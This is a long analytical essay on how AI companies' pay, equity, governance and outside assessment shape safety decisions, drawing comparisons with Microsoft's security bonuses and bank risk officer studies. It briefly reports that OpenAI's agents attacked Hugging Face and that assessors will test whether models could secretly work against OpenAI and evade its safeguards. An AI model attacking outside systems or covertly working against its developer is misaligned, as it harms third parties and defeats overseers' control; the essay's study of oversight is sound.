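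The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic cannot lead this race without also racing to build superintelligent AI, and that competitors will copy both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks its better practices do not make up for the faster progress. He grants that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing against its own interests. Others suspected Amodei of marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Alberto mentions this reading in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* but sets it aside and takes Amodei's worries at face value. A proposal that slows every company equally does little to hurt the leading ones, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice alone.

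### Two resignations

Having founders who believed in safety in charge did not reassure all of Anthropic's staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before version 3.0 took effect. In a public letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organization, to let values govern actions. CNN reported that Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety, which corrected some headlines but did not address his complaint. Dylan Scandinaro also left early in the year, to run preparedness at OpenAI, but he seems to have left for a bigger job rather than in protest.

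Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Giving up the shares makes it more credible that he believes his warning, but it does not show that anyone at Anthropic overruled a safety objection. Neither he nor Sharma is known to have named a release he tried to stop.

Amodei published his September essay within days of Coxon's resignation, but Anthropic had already promised on August 31 to say more about slowing the industry. The resignation may have affected the essay's public reception more than its content. Alberto credits Coxon with helping to bring worries about AI safety into the mainstream. In his November essay, Amodei indirectly answered people who share Coxon's fears, writing that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. That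 decision would rest largely with people who have spent years and staked their fortunes on the belief that AI can be built safely.

### One group of people, two jobs

When a company's leaders believe in safety, its safety staff have advantages they lacked at OpenAI, where Superalignment could not get the computing power it was promised. A chief executive who cares about security can approve the transfer of 150 engineers without anyone having to go over his head. An officer who helps run research sees training plans early, which OpenAI hoped to achieve by merging its safety and research teams. He is also hard to ignore or dismiss, and he does not depend on a promotion. A separate safety executive might need years to gain that influence.

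The drawback is that Amodei and Kaplan, who have the final say, judge work they are responsible for, and their founders' equity gives them a large stake in the result. Anthropic applies a stricter standard to outsiders who review its Risk Reports. These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, a condition Amodei and Kaplan could not meet, and individual reviewers also cannot have close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

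Founders who have worked together for years may also make the same mistakes. Suppose a release needs two approvers, each of whom would wrongly pass an unsafe model one time in five. If their errors are independent, both will pass it only one time in 25. If they share the same assumptions and evidence, both could pass it close to one time in five, and the second approval adds almost no protection. But independent approvers also block more safe models. If each would wrongly block a safe model one time in ten, two independent approvers would block it 19 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for two who always agree. The extra delays are worth accepting if a mistaken release could do far more harm than a mistaken delay.

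Anthropic could get a more independent judgement without removing Kaplan from safety decisions. The Trust could appoint a second officer with no research duties and no equity, and Anthropic could require that person's approval for Risk Reports and publish any disagreement between the approvers. Outsiders know of no case in which Kaplan refused a plan that Amodei wanted.

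## What AI company leaders are paid for and graded on

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and its prospectus is the fullest public account of what an AI company pays its leaders. OpenAI has postponed its listing, so there is no comparable document showing what Sam Altman and his colleagues earn. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. If that is still true, he gains mostly reputation and power from OpenAI's growth, and a bonus formula can't adjust either of them.

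### Founders' shares and salaries

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each have a salary of $1.38 million a year, according to Financial Express. The board also awards them shares, which they earn over time. None of the conditions Financial Express describes involves safety. The company can take back pay after correcting its published accounts, but that rule would not apply if an Anthropic model caused a disaster and the accounts were accurate.

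The board could attach safety conditions to future awards, but the conditions would have little effect on the founders. In 2026 the board gave Dario Amodei options and share awards covering about 4.3 million shares. He already held about 240.6 million, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*, so the new awards equaled less than 2 percent of his existing stake. Conditions would matter more to executives who joined later. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received options on 14 million shares when he was hired in 2024, and his awards for 2026 cover another 3 million.

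A founder's salary is small compared with the value of the founder's shares, as Anthropic's first day of trading shows. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at just over $97, a rise of 17 percent (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The table compares Amodei with a hypothetical safety executive who earns the $555,000 that OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness and holds $5 million in equity. The $5 million is an assumption, because OpenAI did not publish the size of its equity offer.

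| | Dario Amodei | Imaginary safety executive |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1.38 million | $555,000 |
| Equity at the offer price | $20 billion | $5 million |
| Gain from a 17 percent rise | $3.4 billion | $850,000 |
| That gain in years of salary | About 2,400 | About 1.5 |
| Loss from a 1 percent fall | $200 million | $50,000 |

If Anthropic's share price rises by just over half a cent, Amodei's shares gain as much as he is paid in a year. The safety executive has less at stake, but would still lose about a month's salary if the price fell 1 percent. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, held 242.4 million shares, slightly more than Amodei.

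Each Anthropic founder has pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to philanthropic causes, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. If Amodei cares only about the 20 percent he would keep, a 1 percent fall in the share price costs him $40 million, or 29 years' salary. The pledge is not binding, and a founder who wants to fund good causes still has reason to want a higher share price.

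Suppose an early release would raise the share price by 1 percent but add a small chance of a disaster that ruins the company and wipes out the founder's stake. The founder can expect to gain financially as long as that chance is below about 1 percent, however much the disaster would harm everyone else. The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. This works like deferred pay, but the delay is too short to cover dangers that take several years to appear.

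Outside shareholders have little power to make Anthropic hurry. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). After the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its models and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting structure makes this promise more believable, because new shareholders can't remove him for keeping it. But Anthropic still has to pay for the computing power it has ordered, and $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments is due within 12 months.

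The founders can keep control after giving up most of their financial interest. Each can sell or give away 98 percent of the shares they held at the listing before losing a say in the special share, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). A founder who did so would gain much less from a rushed release, but also lose much less if the company failed.

The three executives whose pay Financial Express describes also have severance agreements. If Anthropic dismisses Amodei without cause, he receives two years' salary, and the awards due to vest in the next 12 months still vest. A similar agreement would be more useful to a safety executive, who is easier to dismiss than a founder. Outsiders seldom learn whether safety executives have one, because American companies have to publish detailed pay terms for only a few top executives.

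Meta pays its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, a salary of $1 a year, so nearly all of his financial incentive comes from his stake in the company. Alphabet, Google's parent, gave its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a large share award in 2022, and much of it depended on how Alphabet's shareholder returns compared with those of other large companies. Neither company's filings disclose what it pays the people who run its AI safety work.

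### OpenAI's exit agreements

Equity can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned and which could be worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement or later broke it. At least one former employee said that refusing to sign had cost them equity worth far more than the rest of their family's wealth.

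Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. According to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Wafd, which summarized a Bloomberg report, OpenAI then told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the clause from its exit papers and released former staff from their promises, except where the promise bound both sides.

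The clause could deter people from speaking even if OpenAI never used it. Suppose a former safety researcher has $3 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the company would cancel it after public criticism. Speaking would then cost the researcher an expected $150,000, while most of the benefit would go to other people. A safety executive would typically have more equity to lose and more damaging information to share.

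In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote in a letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate structures would not be enough to change this. They also complained that whistleblowers had too little protection. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quoted the letter a month later, when OpenAI moved Madry out of the preparedness post.

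OpenAI's change protects vested equity, but employees who leave still give up their unvested equity, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. Employees of a private company also depend on it for permission and opportunities to sell their shares. In 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell back up to 20 percent of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A company that decides who can take part in such sales can punish critics by excluding them, without cancelling their equity.

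Listing on a stock exchange removes much of that leverage. Anthropic's ordinary employees could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day, and the remaining restrictions on most holders end within 180 days. After that, employees can sell vested shares on the public market and speak freely about safety, within the limits of confidentiality. Those who have become rich can also afford to resign, which may make it harder for the company to keep experienced safety staff.

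### Microsoft ties bonuses to security

Microsoft is the clearest case of a large technology company changing executive pay after a safety failure, although the failure involved cybersecurity, not AI. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret code that proves a login is genuine, to read email at 22 organizations. The victims included the US commerce secretary. In a review published in April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable, blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The board also criticized Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months.

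The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors take direct charge of improving security and consider delaying new features until it had improved. In May Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to "do security" if they had to choose between security and another priority. In June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that from July 2024 cybersecurity would determine one third of the individual performance part of each senior leader's bonus. Microsoft also added security to every employee's performance review.

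Security decides a third of one part of the bonus, and the bonus is a small part of the pay. In the year before the rule took effect, Nadella's pay came to about $79 million, of which about $71 million was shares. Under the usual formula, his cash bonus would have been about $10.7 million. If individual performance decided 30 percent of such a bonus, security would decide 10 percent of it, or about $1.1 million, which is little more than 1 percent of his pay.

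Nadella lost more than that under the old rules. He asked the directors to cut his cash bonus because of the security failures, and they reduced it by about $5.5 million, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63 percent because of the share awards.

Microsoft changed what its staff worked on. By September 2024, it reported that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its security programme and that it had removed 730,000 unused applications from its systems. Each unused application is a possible way in for an attacker, so removing them probably helped. But an executive can also raise the number of removals quickly, whether or not attackers would have used those applications.

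Microsoft also postponed the launch of Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of a user's screen. It had planned to release Recall to buyers of new computers on June 18, 2024, but postponed the release on June 13, the day Smith testified, after security researchers showed how easily an intruder could steal the stored data. Microsoft redesigned the feature so that users had to switch it on and the data was better protected. This case is better evidence than most because Microsoft abandoned a plan that had a date. But the bonus rule had not taken effect, and the researchers' criticism and the hearing are enough to explain the delay.

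A year into the scheme, in July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft had released a fix earlier that month, but it did not fully repair the flaws. One failure doesn't show that the scheme was useless, especially in software that customers run on their own machines and that contains a lot of old code. Nadella's pay rose again that year, to about $96 million. No public evidence separates the effect of the bonus from the effects of the government's criticism and the engineers assigned to the work. The review board did not do a follow-up review, because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

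An AI company that copied the scheme could satisfy it by counting closed tickets or trained staff. It would learn more by scoring executives on how well a new safeguard withstood an attack by people who did not report to them. The directors would also have to tie enough pay to the score for it to matter to the executives, given the value of their shares.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

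Outside organizations can affect an AI company's reputation by grading it. The best-known grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and the quality of the company's safety rules.

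The institute collected public documents up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies from A to F in six areas, but each expert graded only the areas they knew. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within an area. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each area, then averaged the six area scores.

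| Company | Summer 2026 | Score | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and raising its grade in a single area from C+ to B− would have added about 0.07 to its overall score. Headlines about OpenAI's lower grade therefore exaggerate what may be a tiny change. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much larger and probably reflects a real difference, at least in what the companies publish.

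The institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. A company could improve its grade by publishing a longer set of safety rules, answering the survey and signing voluntary agreements, without testing any model more thoroughly. The institute also organized a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, and one indicator rewards companies for endorsing it. A company that disagrees with the statement gets no credit on that indicator, even if it makes its models safer. Other indicators, such as the models' results on outside safety tests, are harder to satisfy with paperwork.

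The experts did notice some gaps between policy and conduct. They rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but the institute concluded that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

Three developments offer some evidence on whether the grades change what companies do.

- Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing fuller safety rules. But legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, and several competitors expanded their rules at the same time.
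- OpenAI received a recommendation in July 2026 to assess the dangers of using a model internally before its staff used it widely. By November it required a safety review at that point. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, however, which gave it a much stronger reason.
- Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February and kept its C+. The institute urged it to reverse the change, and Anthropic has not done so.

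No company is known to have delayed a model or added a safeguard because of a grade. The Index may still help safety staff, who can use a low grade to argue for a change they already wanted, and it could influence customers and job applicants. But a company that would lose only a few tenths of a point has little reason to give up a profitable release, particularly when the best grade in the industry is a C+.

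### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to regulating the incentives of people who assess risk. Following the code is one way for providers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

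The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that follow it to describe in their safety frameworks who is responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose. Commitment 8 adds that these people must have enough resources and that the company must promote a healthy risk culture. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the chapter's examples of such a culture include incentives and independence that discourage staff from taking excessive risks and encourage unbiased assessments. Because these are only examples, the code does not require any particular bonus, weight or clawback.

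The code is more specific about separating duties. A company can meet the requirement on responsibility by, among other things, assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Kaplan would not fit that description because he is Anthropic's chief science officer. An executive in Mia Glaese's position, under OpenAI's chief research officer, would not fit it either if the job included research. Each company could formally separate the duties by naming somebody else, but that executive might have few staff, no say over releases and a boss who runs research.

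OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how little a company has to make public about pay and staff incentives. It mentions neither, though it is a summary of a longer document that may contain more. For European purposes, it assigns oversight of systemic risk to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary. Directors of a subsidiary normally answer to the parent company, so their oversight would be more credible if OpenAI showed that they could stop a release in Europe even if the parent company objected.

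The code's drafters also warned that legal protection for whistleblowers was limited, and asked the European AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for their reports. Whistleblowers could use it to report a company that punished staff for acting on the good incentives written into its own framework.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A few days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

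Some signatories could keep much of this promise without changing anything. OpenAI, for instance, already had a Safety and Security Committee. An outside auditor would add something new if it could choose what to examine and publish the result. If the company picks the auditor, sets the questions and receives the report in private, the audit may still find problems, but outsiders won't know whether the company fixed them.

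### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI presents its work with outside assessors as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord. Altman had already made a stronger promise on September 12, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for independent evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the evaluators' role as assessing both AI systems and the practices of the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined outside assessments more narrowly, as evaluations of the company's models that confirm or add to the evidence about their capabilities and safeguards.

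On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, and the blogger thezvi has set out the terms.

| Organization | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
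| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors will see material that outsiders normally can't, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal weakens its conclusions, which should stop OpenAI from removing important evidence unnoticed.

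The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee may be the only source for an event that left no record, such as a manager persuading a safety executive to drop an objection.

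Thezvi welcomes the agreements and considers the four organizations good choices, but he thinks the agreements fall well short of employee-level access. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an evaluator's main job. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research examine records of that attack, so deeper access is possible when the company agrees.

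OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. That concern is reasonable, because an employee, or an outside assessor with the same access, could do serious harm by leaking model weights or security flaws. But secrecy is harder to justify for records of how the company made a decision, because an assessor could read them on OpenAI's premises without copying them.

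The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. After their dismissals, written permission to speak to the assessors will help only if employees trust it.

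An arrangement like this could produce good technical reports without changing OpenAI's decisions. The assessors can't stop a release, and OpenAI has not promised to act on their findings. A second assessment by Transluce, which both sides intend to hold in early 2027, would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. If Transluce can compare the test results with the launch plans made before them, it could find out whether a bad result has ever changed a plan.

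## Banks: three tests of whether chief risk officers reduce risk

Banks have employed chief risk officers since at least the 1990s, in large enough numbers for statistical comparisons that are not yet possible with AI companies.

Individual cases and statistical studies both give mixed evidence on whether chief risk officers reduce banks' risk. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive, and a run by depositors brought it down the following year. But JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a risk committee of directors in 2012, when a flawed trading strategy cost it $6 billion, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out. Of three statistical studies, one links risk officers to smaller extreme losses, one links them to riskier trading and one finds no reliable change.

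### Powerful officers and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, set out to measure how much power banks gave their risk officers. They searched the filings of the 74 largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with publicly traded shares in the United States. For each year from 1999 to 2007 they recorded five things:

- whether the risk officer was one of the company's executive officers
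- whether the risk officer was among its five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any director from outside the management on the board's risk committee had banking experience
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They combined the answers into an index of the risk function's strength, using a statistical method that gives most weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together. The 2010 index leaves out whether the bank had a risk officer, because some banks may have had one without reporting it.

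Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index with tail risk, which is exposure to rare, very large losses. They measured it by how far a bank's shares fell, on average, on the worst 5 percent of days for the American stock market. Between 2000 and 2008, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 0.62 standard deviations less tail risk the next year. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.)

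Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) extended the study in a revised manuscript with the same title, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2013. It covers 72 banks from 1995 to 2010, adds the presence of a risk officer to the index, and measures tail risk on the worst days for each bank's shares. On those days, about 13 a year, the average bank's shares fell 4.7 percent. A score one standard deviation higher on the index was associated with 5.4 percent less tail risk in comparisons between banks, and 13.2 percent less in comparisons of the same bank across years. By the larger estimate, the average fall on a bad day would have been about 4.1 percent instead of 4.7. For the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, the reduction was 10.6 percent.

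The pay data behind the index are incomplete. American companies must disclose pay for only their five highest-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in about a fifth of the yearly records. When a bank's risk officer was not among the five, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth executive. They argue that this assumption makes weak officers look stronger than they were, which would hide part of any effect.

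A bigger problem is that cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and take fewer risks. In a hypothetical example, half of all banks are cautious and their shares fall 4 percent on bad days, while the other half are bold and theirs fall 5.4 percent, whatever the risk officers do. If 70 percent of the cautious banks and 30 percent of the bold ones have a powerful officer, the average fall will be 4.42 percent at banks with powerful officers and 4.98 percent at the others. Powerful officers would seem to reduce losses by 11 percent even though they had no effect.

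Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of such lasting differences after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks whose shares had fallen unusually far that year had weaker risk functions over the next decade. They did not strengthen those functions more than other banks did, which suggests that the bad year had not changed their approach to risk.

Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between banks, and a stronger risk function was still linked to lower tail risk. But a bank's attitude to risk can also change. After a scare, it may promote its risk officer and sell risky assets in the same year, which makes it look as if the officer caused the sale. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, though they considered the two explanations very difficult to separate.

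It is also unclear what the officers prevented. In the 2010 paper, banks with strong risk functions before the crisis held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives during it. In the revised version, neither result holds once the calculation allows for the disproportionately large positions of the biggest banks, though banks with strong risk functions still had fewer bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite Keys and colleagues, who found lower default rates on loans from mortgage lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay.

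Some chief executives' pay rose in value when the share price swung more widely, which rewarded them for taking risks. Their banks tended to have stronger risk functions, perhaps because directors used the risk function to offset that incentive. Banks with stronger risk functions had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but not in ordinary years. Investors seem to have valued strong risk functions only in the crisis, so a risk officer who objects to a profitable business in a good year can't count on shareholders to see the benefit.

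### How a risk officer could add risk

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price, an interest rate or a borrower's ability to repay a loan. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) tries to explain why American banks bought so many new and complex derivatives while they were appointing chief risk officers.

They studied the 157 largest banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use credit derivatives, swaps and options traded privately between two parties. With these contracts, the other party may fail to pay, or the bank may not be able to get out at the expected price. But these banks were not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. If they had simply been expanding all their trading,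 they would probably have used more of those too.

Pernell and her co-authors suggest two mechanisms. One is that the risk officers wanted the derivatives. Risk experts had gained influence in banks during the turbulent 1980s but lost some of it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a catastrophe. To show they were still useful, they began to present themselves as able to raise profits. Their goal became the highest risk-adjusted return, meaning the most profit for a given amount of risk. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk officers saw a bank's financial cushions as a margin for error that "didn't serve shareholders", and that they used derivatives to raise risk to the edge of the allowable limits.

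That goal is reasonable if the bank measures risk correctly, but rare disasters are easy to miss. A contract might earn $1 million in 99 years out of 100 and lose $150 million in the other, for an average loss of about $500,000 a year. The bank would still have a 90 percent chance of going ten years without the large loss. A risk officer who relied on those ten years would see a steady profit and no risk, and could recommend buying more of these contracts, sincerely believing that the bank was using its capital well.

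The officers' behaviour surprised sociologists who study regulation. Compliance specialists often exaggerate the danger of government punishment, which makes their work more important and tends to make companies overcautious. *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), UC Irvine's summary of a talk by Dobbin, presents risk officers as an exception. Many banks appointed them in response to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The officers advertised their ability to comply with the law while, in Dobbin's view, taking their banks to the edge of what was safe.

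Pernell and her co-authors call the second mechanism organizational licensing, after moral licensing, psychologists' term for people's tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing good. In Dobbin's account, trading desk managers policed their own risks less once the bank had appointed a risk officer. A manager who used to ask whether a trade could ruin the bank might now assume that the risk officer had checked. If the officer assumed that the desk understood its own trades, nobody would examine the danger closely.

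Licensing can increase risk even when the risk officer is cautious and competent. Suppose that before a bank appoints a risk officer, desk managers catch 60 of every 100 dangerous trades, so 40 go ahead. After the appointment, the managers catch only 30, and the officer stops 40 percent of the remaining 70, or 28, so 42 go ahead. The bank would be slightly less safe, even though the officer could show the board a list of 28 dangerous trades stopped.

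The growth in derivatives fits both mechanisms, but the risk officers may not have caused it. A bank that plans to expand in complex derivatives has good reason to hire someone who understands them. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk functions, which fits this explanation. Holdings at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo grew sharply after the appointments, which gives some support to Pernell and her colleagues, but the banks may have planned that growth before they hired the officers.

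Larger holdings also don't always mean larger losses, because banks can use derivatives to protect themselves as well as to speculate. Pernell noted that many Canadian banks appointed risk officers before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. She suggested that Canadian officers may have understood their job differently, or that chief executives and large investors may have restrained them.

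Risk officers' ideas of the job also varied in other ways. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of the role in banking, found that some wanted to influence important business decisions as experts, while others wanted to build risk into how the bank measured performance. If the job differs this much between banks, an average across all banks with a risk officer may describe few of them well.

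### When regulators required the post

A legal requirement to appoint a risk officer makes it easier to separate the officer's effect from the reasons for the appointment, because some banks would not otherwise have appointed one. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American law that reformed financial regulation after the financial crisis.

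The Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the detailed rules, added a requirement that banks with at least $50 billion have a chief risk officer who has experience in assessing risk and reports directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. It proposed this rule in 2011 and finalized it in March 2014, and the larger banks had to comply by January 2015.

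The researchers collected data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change over the same period. If risk fell more at the banks that had to appoint a risk officer than at the banks that already had one, the officers may have caused the difference. Events that affect both groups equally, such as an economic recovery, cancel out. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new rule.

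Of the 23 banks above the $50 billion threshold, 19 already had a risk officer when the Act passed, so the test depends on the other four. The table shows the standard deviation of the banks' daily share returns, a measure of how widely the share price swings.

| | Before the Act | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 banks that already had a risk officer | 3.2% | 1.7% | −1.5 points |
| 4 banks that had to appoint one | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 points |

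Risk fell in both groups, but by 0.3 points less at the four banks, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers adjusted for size, profitability and other characteristics, the gap grew to 0.4 points and became statistically significant. This gap is equivalent to an increase in risk of about 23 percent of the median bank's level. Tail risk showed a similar proportional increase, but the estimated chance of default and the use of derivatives did not change significantly.

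The apparent increase probably comes from the financial crisis rather than the new risk officers. The 19 banks' share prices swung much more widely in 2008 and 2009, so their swings had more room to shrink afterwards, which made the four banks seem to get riskier by comparison. When the researchers left out those two years, the increase in share price swings disappeared.

The second method, regression discontinuity, compares banks just above a legal threshold with banks just below it. A bank with $10.5 billion in assets should be much like one with $9.5 billion, except that only the larger one must have a risk committee. A sudden difference in risk at $10 billion would suggest that the requirement had an effect. The researchers found no such difference. They could not run this test for risk officers, because only two suitable banks were just below the $50 billion threshold and only one was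 just above it.

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), the version published in the *Journal of Banking & Finance*, found no evidence that the committee or the officer affected bank risk. The 2019 data support this conclusion reasonably well for committees, since 14 banks had to create one and 38 already had one. The evidence on officers is weak because there were only four banks in the test. One unusual bank could create or hide an effect, and the researchers could easily have missed a reduction as large as the one Ellul and Yerramilli reported.

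The new requirements may have had little effect because some banks filled the post without giving the officer any power. Closer attention to risk may also have led some banks to take less of it and others to take more, because they now trusted their controls. The two changes would then cancel out on average. Between 2005 and 2015, the average number of times the word "risk" appeared in banks' annual filings rose from 170 to 322. It rose by similar amounts at banks that had to appoint an officer and at those that already had one.

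### Presence and power

The three results are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the researchers measured different things.

| | Ellul and Yerramilli | Pernell and colleagues | Balasubramanyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and years | 74 banks, 2000–2008, then 72 banks, 1995–2010 | 157 banks, 1995–2010 | 94 banks, 2005–2015 |
| What they studied | The officer's rank and pay, and the board's oversight of risk | Having a chief risk officer | Having to appoint a risk officer or create a risk committee |
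| Main measure of risk | Share price falls on the worst days | Use of newer derivatives | Daily swings in the share price |
| Result | Less risk with a stronger risk function | More derivatives with an officer | No reliable change |

A bank can have a risk officer whom the heads of its trading businesses outrank and can safely ignore. In Ellul and Yerramilli's later sample, banks had a risk officer in 81 percent of the yearly records, but the risk officer was an executive officer in only 40 percent. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a risk officer, so having one could not explain why some came through the crisis better than others.

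The two groups of researchers also counted risk officers differently. Ellul and Yerramilli included a chief credit officer or chief lending officer who oversaw risk across the whole company. Balasubramanyan and her colleagues required the word "risk" in the executive's title. They would count a new appointment if a bank gave an experienced credit officer such a title in 2012, even though little else might have changed. Such cases would make a real effect harder to find.

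The banks' reasons for creating the post may also differ from their reasons for making it powerful. The four banks without a risk officer in 2010 had less volatile share prices than the 19 banks with one, both before and after the law. Across all 94 banks, share prices were also more volatile at those with a risk officer, by about 0.2 points after adjustment for other differences. Riskier banks may have needed the post more, and among banks that had it, the more cautious ones may have given the officer higher rank and pay. Together, these tendencies would link having an officer to more risk and having a powerful one to less, even if officers changed nothing.

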